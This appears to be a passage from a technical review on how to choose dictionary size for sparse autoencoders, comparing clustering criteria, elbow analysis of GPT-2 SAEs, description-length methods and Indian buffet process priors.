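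### Silhouette, gap statistic and BIC

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, compares how tight a cluster is with how far it lies from its neighbours. For one point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the rule is to choose the $k$ with the highest average. A point with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ scores 0.75, while a point midway between two clusters scores about 0. On Schubert's 25 clusters the average was highest at 21, where clusters that touched were still joined. The silhouette also can't reveal that data has no clusters, because $b$ doesn't exist when $k = 1$. It gave four clusters for the evenly spread data.

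The gap statistic deals with this by comparing the data with featureless data. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap statistic*, define it in terms of the within-cluster error $W_k$, which for k-means is the SSE:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = E^*[\log W_k] - \log W_k$$

The first term is the average over simulated data sets with no clusters, usually spread evenly over the same range as the real data. The rule is to take the smallest $k$ for which

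$$\text{Gap}(k) \ge \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$$

where $s_{k+1}$ allows for random variation in the simulations. A cluster is then whatever lowers the error by more than chance would. In the simulations by Tibshirani and colleagues, this usually worked better than earlier methods. In Schubert's test it correctly returned one cluster for the bell-shaped cloud, but it found several in the evenly spread data. That is a surprising failure, since evenly spread data is exactly what the rule uses for comparison. On the harder data sets, the answer also changed with the random seed.

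The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) treats each cluster as one component of a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud). It is

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log L + p \log n$$

where $L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, $p$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $n$ is the number of data points. The lowest value wins, so an extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters.

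This works if the data comes from a limited number of Gaussians. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, points out that real data almost never does, and that the chosen number of clusters then grows without limit as more data arrives. Suppose one cluster is slightly lopsided, and fitting it with two Gaussians instead of one raises the log-probability by 0.001 per point. In one dimension, the second Gaussian adds three parameters. With 1,000 points, the better fit lowers the first term by 2 and the extra parameters raise the penalty by about 21, so BIC keeps one Gaussian. With 100,000 points from the same distribution, the first term falls by 200 and the penalty rises by about 35, so BIC favours splitting the cluster.

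### Why stability can mislead

Another approach avoids defining a cluster. It repeats the clustering on different samples and chooses the $k$ for which the results agree best. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines the instability of a method as

$$\text{Instab}(k, n) = E\left[d\big(C_k(S),\, C_k(S')\big)\right]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are two samples of $n$ points, $C_k$ is the clustering that each produces, and $d$ measures how much the two clusterings disagree. If data has four groups at the corners of a square, asking for two clusters might give a horizontal split on one sample and a vertical split on the next. Asking for five means dividing one of the four groups, and which one may change from sample to sample. Only four gives the same result every time.

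But the example depends on the square's symmetry. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved that, with enough data, a method that always finds the clustering with the lowest error is stable whenever that clustering is unique, which can happen at the wrong $k$ as well as the right one. For points spread evenly along an interval, the best clustering is unique at every $k$, so every $k$ is stable even though none is correct.

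Their second example has two groups of equal weight, spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With $k = 3$, k-means can split either group with the same average squared error, 0.833, so the result is unstable, as it should be when there are only two groups. But if the right-hand group holds 51% of the points, splitting it gives an error of 0.823, while splitting the left-hand group gives 0.843. With enough data, k-means then always splits the right-hand group, so three clusters look stable.

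Von Luxburg offers a partial defence. The theorem assumes a method that always finds the best clustering, but real k-means often gets stuck at different solutions depending on where its centres start. For two well-separated Gaussians on a line, with suitably placed initial centres, real k-means is stable with two clusters and unstable with three. With too few clusters, it can be stable or unstable. Von Luxburg expects the same pattern to hold more generally, but only for around ten clusters, and calls it "pretty useless" to ask whether data contains 100 clusters or 105. SAE dictionaries are far larger, with thousands or millions of latents.

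### Choosing a number means choosing a granularity

Hennig attributes these conflicting answers to the lack of a unique true number of clusters. Each rule defines the best number instead of estimating one that already exists, so the user has to decide which definition suits the purpose. In Hennig's account, choosing the number of clusters means deciding what granularity the application needs.

Animals, for example, form subspecies, species, genera and families, and data on their traits or genes may show groups at several of these levels. A researcher looking for species has to specify how similar the members of a species must be and how separate one species must be from another, because the data can't determine either.

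Hennig distinguishes realist aims, where the goal is to discover groups that exist independently of the analysis, from constructive aims, where the goal is to divide the data usefully. Looking for canonical units in a network is a realist aim, and picking a dictionary for unlearning is a constructive one. He adds that even a realist aim requires deciding which real structure matters, since people can be grouped by occupation, wealth or education, and each grouping is real.

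Once the purpose is fixed, the data can still show that a clustering serves it badly. Hennig's *What are the true clusters?* (2015) argues that researchers make clustering scientific by being open about their requirements, not by finding a unique answer. It also acknowledges that reality seems to force some distinctions on us.

The same reasoning applies to SAEs, except that a network computes with its activations. Evidence about which distinctions the network uses could therefore support a realist answer in a way that a table of animal measurements can't. None of the rules above uses such evidence.

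### Clusters divide the data, but latents add up

K-means is in effect an extreme kind of SAE in which exactly one latent is active on each input and its activation is always 1, so the reconstruction is the nearest cluster centre. Ordinary SAEs relax both restrictions, which affects each rule differently.

The silhouette is the rule least suited to dictionaries because it needs every point to belong to one cluster. The activation vector at "Canada" can combine "country", "starts with C" and "noun", so there is no single $a$ or $b$ to calculate. Any measure that rewards separation would also give a low score to a good dictionary containing both "dog" and "labrador", because every labrador activates both.

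The reasoning behind the elbow method is also weaker for dictionaries. A cluster centre added beyond the true number can only divide an existing group, but a latent added to a dictionary can also represent a combination of existing latents, which frees a place for something else. Twenty latents with three active at a time allow 1,140 combinations, and k-means would need a separate centre for each.

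The gap statistic could be applied to SAEs by training them at each width on both real activations and featureless vectors. Evenly spread vectors would be too easy a comparison, since real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the activations would be fairer. Even then, a large gap would show that the activations have structure that suits a sparse description at that width, but not that the latents are the network's features.

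Of these rules, stability applies most directly to dictionaries, because we can compare SAEs trained from different random seeds, but it has the same weakness as it does in clustering. Many latents in Peng and colleagues' smallest Gemini SAE were reproducible but didn't persist in larger SAEs.

Von Luxburg also considers clusters with complicated shapes, which k-means can only cover in pieces. Whether it splits such a cluster into five pieces or seven hardly matters, as long as a later step joins them. The same could be true of latents that each cover part of a ring representing the days of the week.

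### Looking for an elbow in GPT-2's dictionaries

The elbow rule can be tried on the eight GPT-2 Small SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained for their stitching experiments. The third column divides each error by the previous one, and the fourth averages the drop in error over the latents added.

| Width | Error | Ratio to previous | Fall per 1,000 added latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | – | – | 35.2 |
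| 1,536 | 2.22 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 39.5 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 42.4 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 0.86 | 0.085 | 43.8 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 0.90 | 0.028 | 43.9 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 42.9 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.005 | 42.4 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 43.9 |

Each doubling of width helps a little less than the one before, apart from a near tie between the fifth and sixth, and the improvement never drops suddenly. The effect on GPT-2's predictions changes just as smoothly. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction loses 8.5% of their benefit over zeroed activations at the smallest width and 2.0% at the largest.

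A formula will still find an elbow, but its location depends on the largest width the researchers tested and how they scaled the width axis. One common method rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and picks the point furthest below the straight line joining the ends. On these figures, it picks 12,288 latents. It would have picked 6,144 if the series had stopped at 49,152, and 3,072 if the series had stopped at 12,288. Plotting the full series with equal spacing for each doubling of width also changes the answer to 6,144.

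Two other things affect the curve's shape. L0 rose from 35 to 42 over the first two doublings, so some of the early improvement came from using more latents at once. All eight SAEs trained on the same 300 million tokens, although wider ones need more. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for GPT-2 Small grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6. If that holds here, the widest SAE needed about 18 times as many tokens as the narrowest, and undertraining may explain part of the flattening.

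BIC is no more helpful, because it would choose the largest dictionary available. This calculation assumes that reconstruction errors are Gaussian with the same spread in all 768 dimensions, and that the training tokens are independent. Each latent adds about 1,537 parameters, which raises the penalty by about 0.0001 per token. The last doubling adds about 5 per token to the penalty, but the fall in error from 1.21 to 1.14 lowers the first term by about 46. This crude version penalizes the SAE's weights but not the activations it sets on every token, which a description-length criterion also counts.

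#### Power laws have no elbow

Gao and colleagues had already found in 2024 that SAE error changes smoothly with width. For TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4, they fitted a formula of the form

$$L(n, k) = A(k)\, n^{-b(k)} + e(k)$$

where $n$ is the width and $k$ is now the number of active latents. The first term is a power law, so each doubling of the width removes the same fraction of it. The second is a floor that no width can remove. The GPT-2 figures roughly fit this pattern too: with a floor of 0.9, each doubling removes between 23% and 28% of the remaining error. That floor is only a value that happens to fit eight points.

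The floor depends on $k$, so it isn't a reliable sign that a dictionary is complete. In the GPT-4 fit, it is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and about 18% with 128. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise, or some other kind of structure, could explain it. They also warn that comparing errors across widths is unfair, because a wider SAE has more latents available for each input, which makes a low error easier to reach.

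A smooth curve isn't evidence against a fixed list of features, though. Suppose every feature is either present or absent and needs exactly one latent. If all features were equally common, the error would fall in a straight line until the number of latents matched the number of features, then stop falling, which would make a perfect elbow. But if the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-1.5}$, the error left after finding the first $N$ features falls roughly as $N^{-0.5}$, or about 29% each time $N$ doubles. The curve then has no elbow near the widths people use, even though the list is finite.

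Data with no discrete features can produce a similar error curve. If points were spread evenly through an 11-dimensional box, each doubling of the number of k-means clusters would reduce the error by about 12% on average, the same as in the GPT-2 series. In a later model by Michaud and colleagues, a mixture of new features and ever finer tiling of old ones also produces smooth scaling. The error curve alone can't distinguish these cases.

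### What a sweep can justify

Researchers often train SAEs at a few widths and compare them. They usually describe width by the expansion factor, which is the number of latents divided by the length of the activation vector. The GPT-2 series runs from a factor of 1 to 128. *Med-SegLens*, a study of medical-image models, compared factors of 8, 16 and 32 on scans of adult brain tumours and chose 16 based on reconstruction quality, dead latents and how interpretable the latents looked.

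That comparison shows only that 16 gave the best compromise on those measures among the three settings tested for that model. The best factor could still be 12 or 24. The high share of dead latents at 32 might also have fallen with different training, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

The choice also doesn't necessarily transfer to other models or data. *Med-SegLens* used 16 again for CT scans of several organs and for photographs of faces, and the latents still matched recognisable parts. This shows 16 was workable there, but not that it was better than the alternatives. In language models, Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same error with $k$ fixed, and that error fell more slowly in larger models as the number of latents grew.

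A sweep is more informative when it measures the result the researchers care about. For example, *Med-SegLens* reports that models trained on adult and childhood tumours share 58.9% of their latents, counting matches with a similarity of at least 0.8. This percentage could change with the expansion factor, because splitting changes which latents are available to match. Repeating the comparison at expansion factors of 8 and 32 would show how far the conclusion depends on granularity.

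The study's practical goal was to correct bad segmentations. It changed the strength of the most active latents in the adult cases where the model had done worst, and this improved 70.6% of them. For that purpose, the most useful sweep would measure the improvement at each width and then confirm the chosen width on scans not used to choose it. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right width for a task, but a test of this kind could do so for one task and one model.

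## Choosing dictionary size by description length

Unlike BIC, the minimum description length (MDL) principle penalizes an SAE for its activations as well as its weights. Under MDL, the best model is the one that lets you send the data in the shortest total message. The first part of the message describes the model, and the second describes the data using the model. A more elaborate model lengthens the first part, so it is better only if it shortens the second part by more.

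Hinton and Zemel used this idea in 1993 to design a training objective for autoencoders. They wanted to combine the strengths of clustering, which is flexible but describes each input by a single item, and principal component analysis, which combines several components but can only compute them linearly.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to SAEs. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the activation vectors for a long text to a receiver, to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active latents for each token, which the receiver decodes to rebuild the vectors. The decoder usually adds very little to the message. For 25,000 latents on GPT-2 Small, at 8 bits per weight, it takes about 154 million bits, or half a bit per token over 300 million tokens.

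### The cost of one token

For each active latent, the sender has to say which one it is and how strongly it is active. If the dictionary has $D$ latents and each activation takes $B$ bits, the description length per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents to reach the same error, but each one takes more bits to identify. Sparsity penalties don't count these extra bits.

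Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three descriptions of GPT-2's activations, with $B = 7$:

| Description | Numbers sent per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token input | 1 | 13,993 |

The last figure, 13,993 bits, seems to be a mistake. Identifying one of the $50{,}257^{128}$ possible inputs takes about 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 to that, which gives 2,006 bits. Multiplying by 7 instead gives 13,993. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest message, but it is the only one of the three that loses information (it explains 93% of the variance).

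The decoder matters much more in extreme cases. A dictionary with one latent for each of 300 million training tokens would need only about 35 bits per token to specify which latent is active and how strongly. But its decoder would need a separate direction for every token, which adds 6,144 bits per token. Minimising description length without counting the decoder would therefore favour memorising the training data.

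### Choosing the SAE with the shortest message

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. Set the largest acceptable error, either in the reconstruction or in the model's predictions.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that meet it.
3. Round the activations as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. Calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded activations and add these up. Entropy is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs, so a latent that is nearly always off costs very little.
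5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a mean squared error of 0.0150 and about 5 bits per active value. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments, some of them little more than points. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest message learned strokes that could be part of several different digits. They couldn't have chosen this SAE by reconstruction error, since all the SAEs had about the same error.

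The strokes are a sensible result, but these SAEs encoded images rather than a network's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the method finds a network's features. Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that description length began to rise at about the width where dead latents became more common, though they didn't test this systematically.

#### The "bounce" in artificial data

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had already suggested defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations. The researchers generated sparse vectors from a known number of factors, projected them into 32 dimensions, and fitted dictionaries with various sizes and L1 penalties. They plotted the error against the total information in the dictionary and its activations, estimated from histograms of the values.

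The curve "bounced" where the dictionary size matched the true number of factors, and dictionaries of that size gave the best trade-offs between error and information. The researchers wrote that such bounces in real data would be significant evidence for "real features", but asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare their MNIST result to this bounce. The comparison is weakened because nobody knows how many strokes MNIST contains. Description length can have a minimum whenever one of its terms rises with dictionary width and another falls, even if the data has no true number of parts.

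### When does splitting save bits?

Description length also gives a test for feature splitting. Suppose two binary features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B. The other has three mutually exclusive latents: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly.

A latent that is active on a share $p$ of inputs costs

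$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input, and the total is the sum over the latents. The result depends on how often A and B occur together:

| Both present on | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents | L0, two latents | L0, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Splitting gives a lower L0 in both cases, but it gives a shorter description length only in the second, where the combination is common enough to justify its own latent. The two dictionaries have equal description lengths when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, or a quarter of the inputs where A occurs.

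The test gives a less welcome result for the coloured shapes. Suppose every input shows one shape, and all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes are equally common. If we consider only "blue" and "square", we should not split them, because two latents take 1.84 bits and three take 2.03. But replacing all six colour and shape latents with nine combined ones reduces the total from 5.51 bits to 4.53. The description is therefore shorter with combined latents such as "blue square", even though colour and shape are independent.

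### Do latents need separate codes?

All these differences arise because the sender encodes each latent separately. Whether A and B are present determines which of the three split latents is active, and vice versa, so a joint code, which accounts for how often latents occur together, would have the same length for both dictionaries. It would take 0.938 bits when the overlap is 1% and 0.680 bits when it is 8%. For the coloured shapes, it would take 3.17 bits with either six latents or nine.

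Coding latents separately wastes bits whenever they are statistically dependent. At 1% overlap, A and B are exactly independent, so the two-latent dictionary wastes nothing. At 8% overlap, it wastes about 0.26 bits, while the split dictionary wastes almost nothing. The six colour and shape latents waste bits because a blue object can't also be red or green.

Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate codes by requiring "independent additivity", meaning that the explanation of several active latents should be the sum of their individual explanations. Otherwise a person would have to learn how latents interact, and 25,000 latents form over 312 million pairs.

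That is a good reason to use a decoder that adds up separate contributions, but not to ignore how often latents occur together, because a receiver who unpacks a joint message gets the same list of active latents and can still read them one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow an exception for tree-shaped dictionaries, where the sender describes a child latent only if its parent is active.

A better defence is that latents which occur independently are useful in their own right, because the probability of any combination can be calculated from the frequencies of the individual latents. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) studied such codes in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*. They also proved that giving a code more output capacity can lower its entropy, as the third latent does at 8% overlap.

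But a network might represent A and B separately and use them for different purposes even if they nearly always occur together in its training text. Because the entropy test depends on how often they occur together, it would still favour a combined latent, and might favour separate latents on another collection of text.

#### The cost of one concept per latent

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, reach a similar conclusion about the data, although they count active latents instead of bits. They assume that each concept is either present or absent and that the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other. They prove that if the best dictionary at a given L0 mixes concepts, a dictionary with one concept per latent can match its error only by using more active latents.

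Mencattini and colleagues' smallest example has three concepts but only two latents, both of which can be active at once. One latent represents the third concept. The other can represent either the second concept alone or the first and second together. The combined latent gives a lower error exactly when the second concept occurs with the first more often than without it. They conclude that, under their assumptions, making latents purer without raising either L0 or the error requires different training data.

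They used this theory to check nine common measures of SAE quality on public SAEs for Gemma. Allowing more active latents and more error should make purer dictionaries possible. For TopK SAEs, a score based on automated written explanations moved in the wrong direction in 89% of comparable pairs. The best measure, which tests whether latents predict labelled concepts, was wrong in 35%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The measures may still be sound, because the theory describes the best possible dictionary at each setting, and trained SAEs may fall short of it.

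### The tolerance can decide the width

The first step of the procedure, choosing an acceptable error, can determine the answer. For Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, with $B = 7$, the bound gives

$$35.2\,(7 + \log_2 768) \approx 584 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 43.9\,(7 + \log_2 98{,}304) \approx 1{,}035$$

bits per token for the smallest and largest dictionaries. The smallest has the shorter message but the larger error (2.72, against 1.14). Someone who accepts an error of 3 should choose 768 latents, while someone who insists on 1.2 has to choose 98,304.

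The bound rises with every doubling in this series, so the procedure always picks the smallest dictionary that meets the limit. A fairer test would retrain the dictionary at each width to reach the same error. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so in this range it would have to reduce L0 by about 4% to 6% to offset the extra bits.

Another option is to charge each SAE for correcting its own errors. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this for the vision model DINOv3. Their description length has four parts: which units are active, their values, the residual and the dictionary. If the residual is Gaussian and equally spread over GPT-2's 768 dimensions, reducing an error of $E$ to a tolerance of $T$ costs about

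$$\frac{768}{2}\,\log_2\frac{E}{T}$$

bits per token, or nothing if $E$ is already below $T$. Adding this to the bound for the GPT-2 SAEs gives a rough total for each width:

| Width | SAE code alone | Total, tolerance 2.0 | Total, tolerance 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 584 | 754 | 1,066 |
| 1,536 | 695 | **752** | 1,064 |
| 3,072 | 788 | 788 | 1,068 |
| 6,144 | 858 | 858 | 1,056 |
| 12,288 | 904 | 904 | 1,041 |
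| 24,576 | 926 | 926 | 1,011 |
| 49,152 | 958 | 958 | **991** |
| 98,304 | 1,035 | 1,035 | 1,035 |

The dictionary width with the shortest description length rises from 1,536 to 49,152 when the tolerance falls from 2.0 to 1.14. Neither minimum is strong evidence for a particular number of features. At a tolerance of 2.0, the minimum is less than 2 bits below its neighbour. At 1.14, most of the gap between the two largest dictionaries comes from a small rise in L0, from 42.4 to 43.9.

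The best dictionary size for continuous features also depends on how much error is tolerated. Suppose an SAE represents a circle of radius 1 with one latent active at a time, each at a fixed strength. It needs about 18 latents to keep the mean squared error to 0.01, and about 36 to keep it to 0.0025. The description is shortest with the fewest latents that meet the chosen tolerance.

Fel and colleagues chose their tolerance by measuring how much precision particular tasks needed. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave them to classifiers trained on the original activations. Image classification and segmentation worked almost as well with 80% of the variance preserved. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. This is a principled way to set the tolerance, but the resulting dictionary is correct only for the task used to set it.

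### How the choice of code affects the result

The formula with $\log_2 D$ gives only an upper bound, partly because it encodes the order of the active latents, which carries no information. Fel and colleagues instead count the possible sets of active units. This would reduce the ordinary GPT-2 SAE's 1,405 bits to about 1,100. It would also lower every total in the table of GPT-2 widths, but both of the best widths would stay the same.

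A larger change is to let one unit contain several directions, as in Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA. Suppose a dictionary has 8,192 blocks of four directions each, and 8 blocks are active. Identifying the blocks takes about 89 bits, while identifying 32 separate directions out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits. The sender also has to transmit 32 values in both cases.

Fel and colleagues compared 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, some with a single direction per unit and others with blocks of several directions. The shortest descriptions generally used small blocks, often of two to four directions, although the best size depended on the type of dictionary and was sometimes one. Description length changed little near its minimum, so they trust the advantage of small blocks more than any exact size. In this case, description length is better evidence about what kind of unit to use than about how many units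 the model has.

Later work has mostly used description length for purposes other than choosing a language model's dictionary size. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 framework for judging explanations of neural networks, measures conciseness by the number of bits needed to describe an SAE's latents. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to messages between AI agents, using 12 bits to identify a latent among 4,096 and 16 bits for its value. These bits measure actual bandwidth, so a shorter message is useful even if no one can interpret it.

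Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that training many SAEs just to compare their description lengths takes a lot of compute. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a training objective that avoids some of this computation. It penalizes the residual, the activations and each dictionary entry used for any of the data, so training can leave surplus entries unused. The strength of these penalties still affects how many entries remain.

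The shortest code may also be unreadable. In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) trained neural networks to compress the activations passed between two halves of GPT-2 Small. After the third layer, their best code used 150 bits per token, compared with 12,288 uncompressed, without making the model's predictions worse. This isn't directly comparable to the SAE's 1,405 bits, because their training objective also rewarded activations that were easier to compress. The objective didn't reward codes whose parts a person could understand separately.

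De Andrade and colleagues' results also show how much a measured description length can depend on the coding method. At the sixth layer, two more complex methods needed about 20% and 89% more bits than the simplest one to predict equally well. Later layers also took more bits than earlier ones, even though processing can't add information about the input. They attribute this to representations that spread out and become harder for the codes to model. So a longer description of a later layer doesn't by itself show that the layer contains more features.

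## Priors that leave the number of features open

Every code corresponds to a probability model, because the best code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome with probability $p$. Bayesian statistics works with the probabilities directly, starting with a prior that assigns a probability to each possible description before anyone looks at the data. Weighting the prior by how well each description fits the data gives the posterior. A nonparametric prior lets the number of clusters or features grow with the data, so nobody has to fix a dictionary size in advance. If the posterior concentrated on the right number, a single fit could replace the sweep over widths.

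### One cluster per item

The best-known nonparametric prior for clusters is the Dirichlet process. A story about a Chinese restaurant explains how it groups data. Customers (the data points) enter a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables (the clusters). Customer $n$ joins table $k$, or starts a new table, with probabilities

$$\frac{m_k}{n-1+\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha}$$

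where $m_k$ is the number of people already at table $k$ and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. Large tables therefore attract more customers, and new tables become rarer but never stop appearing. The order of arrival has no effect on the probability of the final grouping.

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, give the expected number of clusters among $N$ points as

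$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + i - 1}$$

which grows roughly as $\alpha \log N$. With $\alpha = 10$, this is about 116 clusters for a million points and 185 for a billion.

The Pitman–Yor process subtracts a discount $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, from the count of every existing cluster and adds the total to the weight for starting a new one. The number of clusters then grows as $N^\sigma$, much faster than logarithmically.

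In a Dirichlet process mixture, each table has its own component, usually a Gaussian, and the people at the table are data points drawn from that component.

### Several features per item

A sparse dictionary needs a different prior, because each activation vector uses several latents at once. Griffiths and Ghahramani's Indian buffet process, from 2005, replaces the tables with dishes. Elvira, Chainais and Dobigeon (2017), in *Bayesian nonparametric Principal Component Analysis*, state the rules:

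- The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha$.
- Customer $n$ takes each dish that others have tried with probability $m_k/n$, where $m_k$ is the number of people who took it, and then tries a Poisson number of new dishes with mean $\alpha/n$.

The dishes are features, and the result is a table of ones and zeros that records which items have which features. The expected number of features after $N$ items is

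$$\alpha\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}\right) = \alpha H_N$$

where $H_N$ is the $N$-th harmonic number. With $\alpha = 10$, it is about 144 for a million items and 213 for a billion. Each tenfold increase in data adds about 23 features.

Every customer takes $\alpha$ dishes on average, so $\alpha$ plays the role of L0. It also determines the total number of features, which makes the buffet a poor match for language models. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had about 44 active latents per token and were trained on 300 million tokens. With $\alpha = 44$, the expected total for that many tokens is about 880 features, yet reconstruction was still improving at 98,304 latents.

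Enough data can overrule a prior, but estimating $\alpha$ from the data doesn't remove this conflict. *Nonparametric Bayesian Sparse Factor Models with Application to Gene Expression Modeling* (Knowles and Ghahramani, 2011) shows that, once the table is known, the only property of it that affects the estimate of $\alpha$ is the total number of features. With a weak prior on $\alpha$, the estimate is about that total divided by $H_N$. For 98,304 features and 300 million tokens, this gives an $\alpha$ of about 4,900, more than a hundred times the actual L0.

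A two-parameter version separates the two quantities. In the notation of *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes* (2012), item $n$ has existing feature $k$ with probability $m_k/(\theta+n-1)$ and a Poisson number of new features with mean $\gamma\theta/(\theta+n-1)$. Here $\gamma$ is the average number of features per item, and a larger $\theta$ means items share fewer of them. Setting $\gamma = 44$ and $\theta \approx 155$ gives about 98,000 features for 300 million tokens. But these parameters play much the same role as L0 and the width, so someone still has to choose them or put priors on them.

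#### How quickly features become rare

The ordinary Indian buffet process also produces too few rare features. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) explains that its feature frequencies fall exponentially with rank. With $\alpha = 10$, each feature is on average about 9% rarer than the one before. In Michaud and colleagues' measurements of Gemma Scope latents, frequency fell much more slowly, as a power law.

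Teh and Görür's three-parameter buffet (2009) has a discount like that of the Pitman–Yor process and produces power laws. Heaukulani and Roy (2015), in *Gibbs-type Indian buffet processes*, describe it as the counterpart of that process for features, as the original buffet is the counterpart of the Dirichlet process. The discount greatly affects the expected dictionary size. With $\alpha = 10$, a discount of 0.5 and the remaining parameter at 1, the buffet gives about 22,500 features for a million items and 714,000 for a billion, though the average number per item is still 10.

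*Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (2015) allows any distribution for the number of features per item, so a user could require exactly $k$, as TopK does. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (2022) criticises the standard versions for producing many unnecessary features when the true number is finite. It proposes a prior under which the distribution of the number of features converges as the data grows. Choosing between these priors means deciding, before looking at the data, whether the number of features is finite.

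### Dictionaries that choose their own size

The buffet rules follow from a model called the beta process, which has an unlimited list of features, each with its own unknown frequency. The probability that an item has a feature equals that feature's frequency, independently of the other features. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Related Time Series via the Beta Process* (2011) explains how averaging over the unknown frequencies gives the buffet rules. Adding a direction for each feature and a strength for each occurrence turns this model into dictionary learning.

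Knowles and Ghahramani used the Indian buffet process to analyse gene expression. They modelled each set of measurements as a sum of hidden factors plus noise, and the table of ones and zeros recorded which genes each factor affected. This makes the directions sparse, whereas an SAE makes the activations sparse. Their algorithm goes through the table one entry at a time, setting each to one or zero at random according to its posterior probability. The number of factors changes during the fit, because the algorithm sometimes proposes new factors and removes any that no longer affect a gene.

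Later models are closer to SAEs. *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis* (Mittal and Sajda, 2020) combines a beta-process prior with a neural network and states that the model learns its dictionary size, though its results are preliminary. *Bayesian Beta-Bernoulli Process Sparse Coding with Deep Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the encoder with a search for the best code for each input and reports lower reconstruction errors and much sparser codes. *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (Zhang, 2022) uses a buffet prior in a nonlinear model, which does better on held-out data than earlier latent variable models in tests on synthetic, biological and text datasets.

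Nobody appears to have published a test of a nonparametric SAE on a language model's activations. Computing time is one likely obstacle. The number of steps in one pass of Knowles and Ghahramani's algorithm is proportional to the number of items times dimensions times features, which is about $2 \times 10^{16}$ for the largest GPT-2 dictionary and its training data. Samplers of this kind commonly need thousands of passes, and they update one entry at a time, which makes poor use of the parallel hardware that SAE training relies on.

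### Does the posterior find the true number?

A Dirichlet process mixture can fail to recover the true number of clusters even in the simplest case. In *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) took data from a single normal distribution with variance 1 and fitted a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions with variance 1, so the components had exactly the right shape. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, they proved that the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0 as the data grows.

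It is tempting to blame the prior for expecting more clusters as more data arrives. According to Miller and Harrison, the main reason is that the prior gives so much probability to very small clusters. With $n$ points and $\alpha = 1$, the prior probability that all of them share one cluster is $1/n$. The probability that one particular point sits alone while the rest stay together is only $1/(n(n-1))$, but any of the $n$ points could be the loner. The total is

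$$n \times \frac{1}{n(n-1)} = \frac{1}{n-1}$$

which is almost the same as the probability of a single cluster.

The data doesn't rule out the extra cluster either. Giving a point its own cluster improves the fit if the point is far from the centre and worsens it slightly if the point is near. In Miller and Harrison's example, this changes the likelihood by an average factor of 1.

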